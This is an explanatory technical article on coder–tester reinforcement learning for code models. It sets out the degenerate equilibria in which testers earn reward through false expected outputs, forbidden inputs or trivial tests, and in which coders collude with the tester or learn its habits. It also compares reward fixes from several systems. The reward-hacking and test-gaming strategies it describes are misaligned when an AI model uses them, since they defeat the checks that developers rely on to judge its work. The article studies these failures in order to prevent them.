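# Degenerate equilibria between code generators and adversarial test generators

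## The coder–tester game and its four failure outcomes

A coder–tester game trains language models to program by reinforcement learning, in which a model samples answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number (the reward), and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well. One model, the coder, writes programs, called candidates, for a stated problem. A second model, or the same model in a second role, is the tester, which writes tests for the candidates. Each test pairs an input with the tester's prediction of the correct output. The coder earns more reward when its candidates pass more tests. The tester's reward is harder to design, because several natural choices let the game settle at a point where one or both sides earn high rewards but the coder stops improving at programming.

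### Why anyone wants generated tests

Code suits reinforcement learning because a machine can run a program and check its output, but someone still has to write the tests. Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, say this is laborious because every test must be right and the tests together must reach the edge cases where a nearly correct program fails. Even curated benchmarks typically have only three to five tests per problem, according to Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, and so few tests will let some wrong programs through. In their threeSum example, where the task is to find all triples in a list that add up to zero, the coder's early program passed the human-written tests but mishandled duplicate triples. Later in training, the tester produced inputs with many repeated numbers, such as [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which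 exposed the error.

A fixed test suite also becomes less informative as the coder improves, because every candidate passes every test on more and more problems. A suite that is far too hard is uninformative too, because a near miss and a hopeless program both count as failures. A tester that trains alongside the coder could in principle keep the tests at a useful difficulty.

So far, coders trained against a live tester are only slightly better than coders trained on human-written tests. In Code-A1, Wang and colleagues trained coders of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters both ways, and the live tester raised the average score across three benchmarks by 0.7, 1.0 and 0.35 percentage points, respectively. Lee and colleagues found their coder roughly level with one that learned from human-written tests. The better argument for a live tester is that it saves effort. Lee and colleagues needed 15,249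 problems, each with a known correct program, but no tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), who present a system called CURE in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, also observe that a test can be much easier to write than a solution. For example, you can see that [3, 1, 2] sorts to [1, 2, 3] without writing a sorting algorithm.

### Programs against tests before language models

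The idea is much older than language models. Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, bred sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps, to sort 16 numbers. The procedure scored a population of networks, kept the better half, then recombined and mutated the survivors. Hillis wanted a short network, and the shortest one known had 60 steps. With randomly drawn test lists, populations of 65,536 networks produced nothing shorter than 65 steps. After a few generations, nearly every surviving network sorted nearly every list, so their scores barely differed.

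Hillis then let the test lists evolve as well. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test lists and scored a point for each one its opposing network failed to sort. The best network from these runs had 61 steps. The runs kept changing for tens of thousands of generations, whereas the earlier ones had stopped changing after a few hundred.

Hillis had a large advantage over anyone who trains a tester today. Any list of numbers is a legal input to a sorting network, and the right output is the sorted list, so no parasite could score with an illegal input or a wrong expected output.

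Andrea Arcuri and Xin Yao applied the scheme to ordinary programs, first in *Coevolving Programs and Unit Tests from their Specification* (2007) and then to repair a buggy sorting routine in *A Novel Co-Evolutionary Approach to Automatic Software Bug Fixing* (2008). *Co-evolutionary automatic programming for software development* (2014) covers seven small problems, including finding a median and classifying triangles. Programs earned fitness for the tests they passed, and tests earned it for the programs they made fail. The right answers came from a formal specification supplied by the user, which limits the method because a typical programming exercise is written in English.

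Researchers in this field also encountered early versions of today's failures. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) addressed "disengagement", in which one population gets so far ahead that all its opponents score the same and selection has no differences to act on. Its remedy was to make the parasites less deadly. Pagie and Mitchell presented evidence that exploitation between the two populations can make the winning strategies less general.

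### One training step

In each step of Code-A1, the coder reads a problem and samples eight candidates. For each candidate, the tester reads the problem and the candidate's code and writes eight suites of five tests. A checker then runs every test input through a reference solution, a trusted program for the same problem. It discards duplicates and inputs that make the reference solution fail, and it corrects any wrong outputs the tester predicted. The surviving tests then run against the candidates. The coder's reward rises with the share of tests passed, and the tester's rises with the share failed. Half of the tester's reward depends on how many of its tests were valid as written.

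A white-box tester sees the candidate's code, while a black-box tester sees only the problem statement. Lee and colleagues' system, UTRL, uses a black-box tester and trains the coder and tester in turn. With the coder fixed, the tester learns to write correct tests that catch as many of the coder's sampled programs as possible. The coder then learns to pass the tester's tests, excluding any that the reference solution fails.

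CURE uses one model as both coder and tester, with no reference solution. Each step produces a table with a row for each candidate program and a column for each test, and each cell records a pass or a fail. Some columns hold ground-truth tests, which come with the dataset and are trusted by the designer. A candidate that passes all of these counts as correct. In *ACE* (2026), the tester writes inputs with no expected outputs, and the method selects training programs using execution statistics alone.

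### What GRPO does with the rewards

Code-A1 and UTRL both update their models with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each answer against the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. If a group of G answers has rewards r₁ to r_G, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then answer i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more probable and one with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the number. Only relative standing matters. An answer with a reward of 0.9 loses ground if its group averages 0.95.

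If all the rewards in a group are equal, whether the answers were all excellent or all useless, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports this in 28 to 45 percent of training batches on maths problems, with models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Across 245 runs, the rate early in training accounted for about 62 percent of the variance in final accuracy. Those runs differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, so some of that correlation presumably comes from problems that were too hard for the model. The loss curves gave no warning, which is a problem in practice.

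In a coder–tester game, a test is worthless to the coder if every candidate passes it or every candidate fails it. Hillis's random lists became useless in the same way.

A designer might also want to reward a tester for writing tests that differ from the others in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group, GRPO changes the objective so that it trains each answer to beat the others. With groups of two, a bonus for pairwise difference has no effect on the update.

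### A running example

One example problem is to return the largest sum of any run of one or more neighbouring elements in a list of 1 to 100 integers. The empty list is a forbidden input.

The coder has written eight candidates. Six are correct on every list the problem allows. On an empty list, four of these six crash and the other two return 0, and the problem gives no reason to prefer either behaviour. The last two are buggy. They start the best sum at 0 and replace it only when they find a larger one, so they return 0 for a list of negative numbers. They also return 0 on an empty list, as the reference solution happens to do.

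The tester has written four tests.

| Test | Four correct candidates that crash on an empty list | Two correct candidates that return 0 on it | Two buggy candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: [1, 2, 3] gives 6 | pass | pass | pass |
| B: [-5, -2] gives -2 | pass | pass | fail |
| C: [] gives 0 | fail | pass | pass |
| D: [1, 2, 3] gives 7 | fail | fail | fail |

A valid test has an input that the problem allows and the correct expected output, so only A and B are valid. A is a trivial test because every plausible candidate passes it, right or wrong. B is a discriminating test because the correct candidates pass it and at least one wrong candidate fails. C uses a forbidden input, and checking it against the reference solution won't reveal the problem, because the reference solution also returns 0. D asserts a wrong answer.

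The four tests affect the coder differently when each is the only test in a GRPO step. A and D give all eight candidates the same reward, so the coder gets no update. B gives each correct candidate an advantage of +0.58 and each buggy one −1.73, as intended. C gives +1 to the buggy candidates and to the two correct ones that return 0, and −1 to the four correct ones that crash, so a step on C makes the bug more common.

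So the tester ought to earn most for B. Here are three rules that a designer might try first.

| Test | Share of candidates that fail | Paid if all correct candidates pass | Coder and tester both paid when tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (trivial) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B (discriminating) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C (forbidden input) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D (wrong answer) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

None of them singles out B. Rewarding the share of failures ranks D highest and C above B. GRPO makes this worse than the raw scores suggest. If the four tests form one group, the average reward is 0.44, B's advantage is −0.51, and D's is +1.52, so the update makes B less probable even though its reward is positive.

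Rewarding the tester when all correct candidates pass gets rid of C and D but gives A and B the same reward. A trivial test is easier to get right than a test of an edge case, so a tester that sometimes miscalculates will get a higher average reward by sticking to tests like A. In CURE, Wang and colleagues reject this rule because it encourages trivial or overly permissive tests.

Rewarding both sides for passes reverses the failure-share rule and favors A. B's advantage is positive at first, at +0.51 against A's +1.18. But as tests like A become more common in the group, the average rises towards 1, above B's 0.75, and B's advantage turns negative.

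Multiplying the failure share by the all-correct-pass rule picks out B, which scores 0.25 while the other three score 0. CURE's reward uses a similar combination. This approach requires knowing which candidates are correct.

### Where the game can settle

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for the coder and one for the tester, such that neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. If U_C and U_T are the rewards of the coder and tester, the pair (c*, t*) is an equilibrium when U_C(c*, t*) ≥ U_C(c, t*) for every coder strategy c, and U_T(c*, t*) ≥ U_T(c*, t) for every tester strategy t. An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome. In a degenerate equilibrium, at least one side earns a high reward, but the coder has no incentive to write correct programs.

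The running example has several equilibria. Suppose both sides earn reward for passes and the tester always writes test A. Every candidate then passes, including the buggy ones, so both sides earn the maximum reward of 1 and neither can improve. The same rule also has a good equilibrium, in which the coder writes only correct programs, the tester writes test B, and both again earn 1. But while two of the eight candidates are buggy, the tester earns more from A than from B, so training moves toward the bad equilibrium.

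The good outcome isn't an equilibrium under the failure-share rule, because against a coder that makes no mistakes, the tester earns nothing from B and 1 from D. If the coder learned to answer 7, the tester could assert that the answer is 8.

The papers on coder–tester games report training runs, some of which settle and some of which collapse, but they do not compute equilibria. Where they use the word "equilibrium", they are describing the shape of the curves. In Code-A1, the evidence for equilibrium is that the number of tests entering a store of past failures converges with the number leaving it. But a curve can also be flat because the tester has no learning signal. For example, if a tester under the failure-share rule has only ever sampled tests like A, all its rewards and advantages are 0, so it does not change, even though B would earn a reward of 0.25. A single lucky sample of B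 could end this stall.

Gao and colleagues studied a related game. They derived the points at which GRPO should settle, then trained a 9-billion-parameter model. All 12 runs for which they had a closed-form prediction ended within 0.018 of it, measured as the summed difference in answer probabilities. However, the players in their game are the answers in one group from one model, so the result does not predict where a coder and a tester would settle.

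In the other game, from *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a proposer writes small Python programs and a solver predicts what they print. In some runs, the researchers rewarded the solver for agreeing with the other answers in its group of 16 and admitted every readable task into training. The answers converged on a shared one, right or wrong, the reward reached its maximum and the gradient vanished. Accuracy fell from about 14 percent before training to below 1 percent. With the same solver reward and a filter that admitted only tasks whose programs ran and gave repeatable output, accuracy reached 67 percent. The researchers observed the collapse and did not derive it as an equilibrium, but it has all the features of a degenerate one.

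Coder–tester training has four outcomes of this kind:

- Tests that assert a wrong answer, like D. A tester that earns reward for failures does best with these, because no correct program can pass them.
- Tests that use inputs the problem forbids, like C. Correct candidates fail over behaviour that the problem never specified, and a buggy one may pass.
- Tests that every solution passes, like A. Any reward for passing favours them, and the pull is stronger when one model plays both roles, since an easy test then raises its own pay as coder (collusion).
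- Coders that learn the tester's habits. No single test shows this one. Suppose the tester's all-negative lists always have exactly two elements. A coder can then add a special case for lists of length two, keep the bug for longer lists and pass everything. If the tester moves on, the coder may drop the special case again, and the pair can go round in circles. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation*, accordingly make the value of adaptive difficulty conditional on its carrying over to opponents other than the current one.

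## Tests that assert a wrong answer

If a tester's reward is the share of candidates that fail its test, and nobody checks the expected output, the tester can earn more by asserting a false answer than by finding a real bug. Correct candidates pass every valid test, so if a share p of the coder's candidates is correct, a valid test earns at most 1 − p. In the running example p is 0.75, so test B's 0.25 is already the maximum for a valid test, while test D, which asserts a false answer of 7, earns 1. The gap grows as the coder improves. At p = 0.95, a valid test earns at most 0.05, while D still earns 1. Writing D also takes no understanding of the problem.

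The tester's only risk is that the coder learns to answer 7, which the tester can avoid by varying the false answer. If it draws at random from k false answers, no program matches more than one time in k on average, so the tester's expected reward is at least 1 − 1/k whatever the coder does. The answers can be large integers, so k can be huge. Neither side can then gain more than 1/k by changing its strategy, so this is nearly an equilibrium, and a degenerate one. A correct program earns slightly less than one that guesses among the false answers, because a correct program never matches any of them.

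### What a false answer does to the coder

If no candidate ever matches the false answer, the coder gets no update. But if one of the buggy candidates has a stray special case that returns 7 for [1, 2, 3], its advantage is +2.65, and the other seven candidates, six of them correct, get −0.38 each. If the tester's errors follow a regular pattern, such as always asserting one more than the true answer, the coder can learn to match them even more easily, since it only has to add 1.

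A tester's honest mistakes can do more damage than D. Suppose the tester shares the buggy candidates' misconception and asserts that [-5, -2] gives 0. The two buggy candidates pass and get +1.73, the six correct ones fail and get −0.58, and the step is the exact reverse of the one B would have produced. This seems most likely when one model plays both roles, because its errors as tester and as coder have the same origin. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) warn of the same problem in program repair in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, since a wrong expected output can introduce errors into correct code. They had Qwen2.5 7B repair 325 faulty programs using generated tests as feedback. When the model worked out each expected output eight times and kept the majority answer, 37.5 percent of the programs ended up correct, compared with 26.2 percent when it made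 a single attempt at each output.

One false test among several valid ones may do no harm. If every candidate faces the same suite and earns the share of tests it passes, D lowers every score by the same amount, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group average. A suite of A, B and D gives correct candidates 2/3 and buggy ones 1/3, which normalises to the same +0.58 and −1.73 as B alone. Under an all-or-nothing reward, however, every candidate scores 0 on that suite. A white-box tester causes a different problem because it writes separate tests for each candidate. Two equally good programs can then score 0.8 and 1.0 on their five tests only because the tester made an arithmetic error in one suite.

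### Dropping the tests that the reference solution fails

Test generators often get expected outputs wrong even when they have no incentive to. In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a problem and a buggy program and asked for a test that would expose the bug. The expected output was right 34 percent of the time. In the bug-fixing tasks of *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a model wrote extra tests to block wrong fixes that the existing tests had let through, and 61.9 percent of the new tests failed on the reference fix. Asking a model to judge the new tests helped little, since 30 of the 61 "blocked" verdicts that execution could check were wrong.

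So designers run the reference solution. In UTRL, Lee and colleagues do this before they compute any reward. Write E(C, T) = 1 if program C passes test T and 0 if it gives another output, crashes or takes more than ten seconds. Let C* be the reference solution. From the tester's suite, UTRL keeps only

V = {T : E(C*, T) = 1}

and runs the M candidates (eight in their experiments) on what is left. The discrimination reward is the share of candidates that fail at least one test in V:

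R_disc = (1/M) Σⱼ [1 − Π_{T in V} E(Cⱼ, T)]

The product is 1 when candidate Cⱼ passes every test in V, so the bracket is 1 when the candidate fails at least one. If every test in the suite is false, V is empty, so the empty product is 1 and the tester earns 0.

The formula printed in the paper, including its third version, differs from the one above. It takes the product of 1 − E(Cⱼ, T) over the valid tests, which equals 1 only for a candidate that fails all of them, so the bracket counts the candidates that pass at least one. In the running example, the printed formula would give the trivial test A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.75. Lee and colleagues describe the reward in words as the share of candidates that fail at least one valid test, and in their worked example four of six candidates do so and the reward is 0.667. Both the description and the example match the formula above, so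 the printed one is presumably an error.

Dropping false tests makes them worthless to the tester, but it doesn't make them costly. A suite with seven false tests and five good ones earns the same R_disc as the five good ones alone, so the tester loses nothing by guessing. Lee and colleagues therefore add a validity reward,

R_valid = Σᵢ E(C*, Tᵢ) / max(N, τ)

where N is the number of tests in the suite and τ = 12 is a floor that keeps very short suites from scoring well. The tester's total is λ·R_disc + (1 − λ)·R_valid, with λ = 0.85.

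Testers were trained for 50 steps at three values of λ. Each tester's suites were then used to pick the best of 32 programs per problem, and the pick was checked against the ground-truth tests.

| λ | Valid tests (%) | Correct picks, 4-billion-parameter coder (%) | Correct picks, 8-billion-parameter coder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (validity only) | 64.3 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| 0.85 | 57.2 | 13.7 | 13.8 |
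| 1 (discrimination only) | 49.7 | 12.3 | 11.5 |

The ordering is what you would expect, but the differences are small. The validity reward bought seven and a half points of validity here, and more than two tests in five were still wrong. In another comparison, plotted over training steps, Lee and colleagues have the invalid share under 35 percent with the validity reward and above 50 percent without it, so the size of the effect is unsettled. (One of their captions attributes the harm of omitting the validity reward to λ = 0. By their own formula that setting is λ = 1.)

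UTRL never scores the coder on false tests, since the coder's reward is the share of tests in V that it passes. The false tests still waste samples. When V is empty, the coder's reward is 0 divided by 0, and the coder learns nothing from the problem in that step.

### Correcting the answer instead

When a test asserts a wrong answer, UTRL discards the input too, even if the input was good. In Code-A1, Wang and colleagues keep the input and replace the wrong answer with the reference solution's output. The original test counts as invalid in the tester's score, but the corrected test still runs against the candidates.

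Until the system has stored earlier failures for a problem, the tester earns

R = 0.5 · (share of its tests that were valid as written) + 0.5 · (share of tests the candidate fails)

The rewards below treat each test in the running example as its own suite and average over the eight candidates. D becomes "[1, 2, 3] gives 6", which is test A. All eight candidates pass it and the tester gets no credit for validity, so the reward is 0. B earns 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. The misconceived version, "[-5, -2] gives 0", becomes B but earns only 0.125. The coder still receives a useful test that UTRL would have dropped.

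If the reference solution supplies the answers, the tester may not need to predict them. Wang and colleagues tried dropping the predictions with their 1.5-billion-parameter models, so that the tester wrote only function calls.

| | With answer prediction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy (pass@5, %) | 27.05 | 11.18 |
| Injected bugs caught by valid tests (mut@5, %) | 26.41 | 21.72 |
| Product of the two (%) | 7.14 | 2.43 |
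| Coder's average on three benchmarks (%) | 56.95 | 56.59 |

The first three rows come from a separate benchmark on which the tester must supply complete tests. When training left out answer prediction, the tester's accuracy there fell below the 16.29 percent the model scored before any training. The coder's scores changed little, falling two points on the HumanEval+ benchmark and rising one on MBPP+.

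Wang and colleagues argue that answer prediction also protects the coder from "impossible tests", inputs so hard that every candidate fails and the learning signal disappears. This is plausible because the coder and tester start from the same checkpoint, so the coder can probably handle an input whose answer the tester can work out. But a drop of 0.36 points in one comparison is weak evidence for this effect. Someone who only wants a better coder, and has reference solutions for every training problem, could probably let the tester write inputs without answers. Answer prediction is worthwhile if the tester must later work on problems without reference solutions.

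*ACE* uses no reference solution and avoids asserting wrong answers by having its tester supply inputs without expected answers. It drops inputs on which every candidate program fails, on the grounds that they usually turn out to be invalid.

### Why breaking inputs come with wrong outputs

A tester has to find an input that makes a program fail, then work out the right output by reasoning, with no correct program to run. Both jobs are hard because programs fail on corner cases, where the obvious procedure goes wrong, and a tester that reasons by the same procedure goes wrong there too. For example, if the task is to find the largest sum of a contiguous run of numbers, [1, 2, 3] is easy to label as 6, but no plausible candidate fails on it. To label [-5, -2] correctly, the tester has to notice that the run can't be empty, which is what the buggy candidates missed.

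Prasad and colleagues measured this on 170 subtly buggy programs, each of which passed between 50 and 95 percent of its tests. In the first condition, a model wrote tests from the problem statement alone. In the second, it also saw the buggy program and was asked for a test that would break it. Each cell below gives the percentage for the first condition, then the second.

| Model | Input breaks the program | Expected output is right | Both |
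|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.76 → 40.59 | 39.80 → 26.86 | 9.02 → 9.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.27 → 39.80 | 57.25 → 40.78 | 13.53 → 14.71 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.29 → 51.96 | 47.25 → 48.43 | 11.37 → 29.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.31 → 54.31 | 63.53 → 58.04 | 17.84 → 33.33 |
| GPT-4o | 23.92 → 54.51 | 57.25 → 60.39 | 17.25 → 33.33 |

Asking the two small models for breaking tests produced more hits but also more wrong answers, so the share of usable tests barely changed. The larger models mostly avoided this trade-off. Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o lost no accuracy, and DeepSeek-V3 lost about five points but nearly doubled its usable tests. The trade-off therefore seems to come from models' limited ability to compute answers, and it should weaken as models improve, since all of these models are now well behind the frontier.

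The second condition changes two things at once, adding a buggy program to the prompt and asking for harder inputs. Some of the lost accuracy may come from a small model tracing the buggy code and reporting what the code would print.

Prasad and colleagues' remedy, UTGen, uses the reference solution to make training data. A model introduces errors into correct programs and proposes inputs, and the researchers keep the inputs for which the broken and correct versions give different outputs. The correct program supplies the expected output, and the test generator learns to imitate the resulting tests. For Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the share of usable tests from 14.71 to 20.20 percent, with output accuracy back at 58 percent.

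### Paying for an attack only when the answer is right

ATGen, a system by Li and colleagues, builds the same two requirements into a reinforcement learning reward. The tester sees a problem and a program known to be wrong, and writes one test. It earns an accuracy reward if the test's expected output matches the reference solution's, and an attack reward if the buggy program fails the test. It can earn the attack reward only if the expected output is correct, which removes the incentive to write test D.

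Li and colleagues then varied the mix but kept the buggy programs fixed. One version dropped the condition and rewarded raw attack, which means the buggy program fails on the input when the reference solution supplies the right answer.

| Reward | Output accuracy (%) | Input breaks the program (%) | Usable: both at once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy + raw attack | 44.67 | 62.56 | 30.07 |
| Correct attack only | 67.72 | 47.53 | 29.74 |
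| Accuracy, correct attack and format | 65.64 | 47.09 | 30.29 |

The usable share, shown in the last column, stays within about half a point of 30 percent across the mixes, even though they differ by 23 points in accuracy and 15 in breaking power. Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the share of program-breaking inputs for which the tester had the right answer. This share was 48 percent under raw attack and 63 percent under the correct-attack reward, but with that reward the tester chose easier inputs and found fewer that broke the program. Changing the reward moved the tester along the tradeoff between accuracy and breaking power but did not improve that tradeoff.

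Li and colleagues use this to argue for adversarial training, in which a code generator keeps supplying buggy programs that pass the tester's current tests. With a 7-billion-parameter tester, this raised the usable share from 34.02 to 36.99 percent. The gain amounts to 27 programs on 911 test cases, and the sampling error on each figure is about 1.6 points, so it is suggestive at best. There was still a trade-off between breaking programs and predicting correct outputs. When they allowed 30 attempts at finding a hard buggy program instead of 10, the share of breaking inputs rose from 47.96 to 49.94 percent, but output accuracy fell from 74.09 to 70.69 percent.

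With a Code-A1-style checker, the reference solution can fill in the answers, so all 62.56 percent of inputs in the raw-attack row become usable tests for the coder, twice as many as the tester can label alone. The coder probably would not gain much from them, since Code-A1's coder changed little when its tester stopped predicting answers.

### Correct tests first, counterexamples second

A weak tester may never earn a reward that requires a test to both assert the right answer and break the program. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Rewards for such counterexamples stayed near zero for long stretches of training, while a reward that ignored correctness would have encouraged tests like D. The paper's method, TCS (Test Cases Scaling), splits training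 into two stages.

In stage 1, the tester is given a problem and one of the coder's recent programs, and it gets a reward of 1 if the reference solution produces the output its test asserts. Copying an example from the problem statement gets 0. In stage 2, the tester is given only programs that fail at least one ground-truth test, and it gets 1 if the reference solution passes its test and the wrong program fails. A crash or a timeout counts as a failure. Xu and colleagues switch to stage 2 when about 75 percent of the tester's outputs are correct, near the point where the stage 1 curve flattens. This took 200 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The same model is both coder and tester, but its programs are rewarded only on the dataset's own tests, so a wrong generated test can't affect the coder's reward.

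GRPO makes sparse rewards worse because every advantage is zero in a group where all the answers fail. Xu and colleagues used groups of 16. If a tester succeeds 1 percent of the time, the chance that all 16 answers fail is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85 percent. At a success rate of 10 percent, it is about 19 percent.

That arithmetic probably explains an apparent conflict with ATGen, whose tester trained well from the start even though it was rewarded only for correct attacks. Li and colleagues' 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models began with usable attack rates of 6.6 and 14.4 percent. If success were equally likely on every prompt, even the smaller model would have had at least one success in a third of its groups of six. It makes sense to measure the starting rate on your own problems before building a two-stage schedule, because you may not need one if the rate is above several percent.

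To test whether stage 2 helped, Xu and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model trained on both stages with one trained on the same budget with the stage 1 reward throughout. The two wrote code about equally well, with 24.09 and 24.23 percent of single attempts correct on competitive programming problems from the TACO dataset. They differed when each had to choose among 16 of its own programs, a task where correct tests help little if they catch no errors. With one public test per problem as a first filter, the stage 1 model's choice was correct for 35.83 percent of problems, rising to 36.70 percent when it also used its own generated tests. The same addition raised the two-stage model's accuracy from 36.26 to 39.40 percent.

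False tests are not much use either. Before any training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 5.63 percent of the problems in a single attempt and 5.78 percent when it used its own tests to pick from 16 attempts. After TCS, the figures were 12.31 and 20.52 percent. Selecting programs this way works only if the tests catch wrong programs more often than they mislabel right ones.

Xu and colleagues support their order of the stages with a plot of training reward, so their evidence concerns early learning. A model trained on the joint reward might eventually have started to improve in a long run.

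### When the reference solution is wrong or too narrow

All these repairs rely on the reference solution, which may be wrong. Xu and colleagues began with the 25,433 problems in TACO and kept the 10,605 that had at least 50 tests. Of those, 7,918 came with submitted solutions, and 6,318 of these had at least one solution that passed every test, leaving about a fifth with none. Some of the problems in that fifth were types that a simple script can't check, such as those with several rounds of input, and for others the submissions were presumably wrong. Lee and colleagues drew their training problems from the same dataset with a looser filter, so some of their reference solutions may be wrong too.

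If the reference solution is wrong, the check can reject correct tests and accept wrong ones. If one of the two buggy programs were the reference in the running example, UTRL would drop B as false and keep "[-5, -2] gives 0". Code-A1 would change B's correct answer to 0, and the coder would then lose reward for a correct program.

A subtler failure occurs when a problem has more than one right answer. Prasad and colleagues define a valid test as one whose expected output every correct program returns, but a checker compares that output with the output of a single program. For example, the statement of Code-A1's threeSum problem doesn't fix an order for the triples, but the tests compare whole lists, so a program that returns the right triples in another order fails. A white-box tester that spots this can make the program fail on any input whose answer has two or more triples. The tester gets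 full credit because the test's expected output matches the reference solution's, even though the test rejects other correct answers.

### The example after the check

The table shows the four tests of the running example under each of these rules, with each test as its own suite. The Code-A1 column assumes no stored failures. The ATGen column is the sum of the accuracy and attack rewards, without the small formatting reward. ATGen and stage 2 of TCS run tests only against programs known to be wrong, so their columns use only the two buggy candidates.

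| Test | UTRL discrimination | Code-A1 | ATGen | TCS stage 1 | TCS stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (trivial) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B (discriminating) | 0.25 | 0.625 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C (forbidden input) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D (wrong answer) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D earns no reward under any of the rules. But under UTRL's rule, C now earns the most. If the four tests form one GRPO group, the advantages are −0.90 for A and D, +0.30 for B and +1.51 for C. B's advantage turns negative once tests like C are common enough to pull the average reward above 0.25. The validity reward doesn't prevent this, because C passes the reference check and so counts as valid.

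ATGen and TCS appear to deal with C partly because both buggy candidates happen to return 0 on an empty list, so they pass it. A wrong program that crashed on an empty list would fail C, and C would then earn as much as B. Only a check on the input itself, such as an input validator, reliably removes C.

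## Tests that use inputs the problem forbids

Running the reference solution on a test shows what one correct program does with the input, but not whether the problem allows that input. Programs often return something on inputs their programmers never considered, and the check then treats that value as the right answer. In the running example, test C passes the check, and marks four correct candidates wrong, only because the reference solution happens to return 0 for an empty list. If the designer had picked the reference at random from the six correct candidates, C would have had a one in three chance of passing.

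Adding good tests to the suite cancels the effect of a false answer like D's, but not the effect of C, which splits the correct candidates. Suppose the suite is A, B and C, and the reward is the share of tests passed. The two correct candidates that return 0 for an empty list score 1. The other six score 2/3, because the two buggy ones fail B and the four correct ones fail C. The advantages are +1.73 for the first two and −0.58 for the other six, so the four correct programs get the same penalty as the two buggy ones.

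### Kinds of bad input

| Input | Example | Result of the reference check |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | the string "1 2 3" instead of a list | usually discarded, because the reference solution crashes |
| Out of range | the empty list | kept if the reference solution returns a value |
| Oversized | a list of 100,000 ones | kept if the reference solution is fast |
| Several acceptable answers | [2, -2, 2], if the task were to return the run itself | kept, with one answer marked as the only right one |

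Some forbidden inputs break a guarantee about structure. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sorting tasks so that each comes after the tasks it depends on. The problem statement guarantees that the dependencies contain no cycles. An input with a cycle has no right answer, but a program may still print something.

Oversized inputs penalise correct programs for being slow at sizes the problem rules out. The running example caps lists at 100 elements, so a candidate that tries every start and end point is correct and needs at most about 5,000 additions. On a list of 100,000 ones, it needs about five billion and times out, while a reference solution that scans the list once finishes quickly. A buggy candidate that also scans the list once passes too. If tests are Python code, the tester can write this list as `[1] * 100000`.

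The last row is a different problem, which an input validator can't fix. The input is legal, and the fault lies in comparing outputs with a single stored answer, as in the threeSum tests that reject a different order of triples. According to Wang, Liu and colleagues, about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a programming contest site, accept more than one answer. These problems need a checker, a program that reads the input and the candidate's output and decides whether the output is acceptable.

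### What the coder–tester systems check

Code-A1 (Wang et al.) counts a test as valid if it is executable, correct and unique, while UTRL only checks the test against the reference solution. Neither system checks the problem's constraints, so out-of-range and oversized inputs pass whenever the reference solution handles them. Code-A1 is more vulnerable to this. If the tester asserts that [] gives 5, UTRL discards the test, but Code-A1 replaces the 5 with the reference solution's 0 and produces test C.

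Xu and colleagues assume legal inputs outright when they analyse TCS. They prove a bound on how often generated tests select a wrong program. Suppose that N programs include at least one correct one, and that the program passing the most of K independent tests wins. Let α be the probability that the reference solution contradicts a test. Let δ be the probability that the reference passes a test and a given wrong program fails it, taking the wrong program that is hardest to catch. If δ is larger than α, a wrong program wins with probability at most

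(N − 1) · exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)

The proof requires a correct program to pass every test that the reference passes, which is guaranteed only for legal inputs. If the correct program fails such a test with probability β, the proof still holds with δ − α replaced by δ − α − β. With δ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a β of 0.2 halves the margin from 0.4 to 0.2, so the same guarantee requires four times as many tests.

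Nothing in the training reward keeps β small. Xu and colleagues reward crashes and timeouts in Stage 2 to encourage tests that reveal infinite loops and unhandled errors, but an illegal input can earn the same reward.

Illegal tests in the dataset make this worse. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) sampled 2,000 problems from TACO, the dataset behind both TCS and UTRL, and found that 18 percent of the tests broke the problem's constraints. TCS uses the dataset's tests to pick out wrong programs for stage 2, so a correct program that crashes on an illegal test can be given to the tester as a wrong one. If the problem has a single right answer for each input, no legal test can make this program fail while the reference passes, so every reward on that prompt reinforces writing illegal inputs. The coder's programs are also run on the dataset's illegal tests.

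### A validator written from the problem statement

An input validator accepts an input only if it meets the constraints in the problem statement. A model can write one from a single prompt. The prompt in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) asks for a Python program that reads an input and prints YES if the input satisfies the restrictions and NO otherwise.

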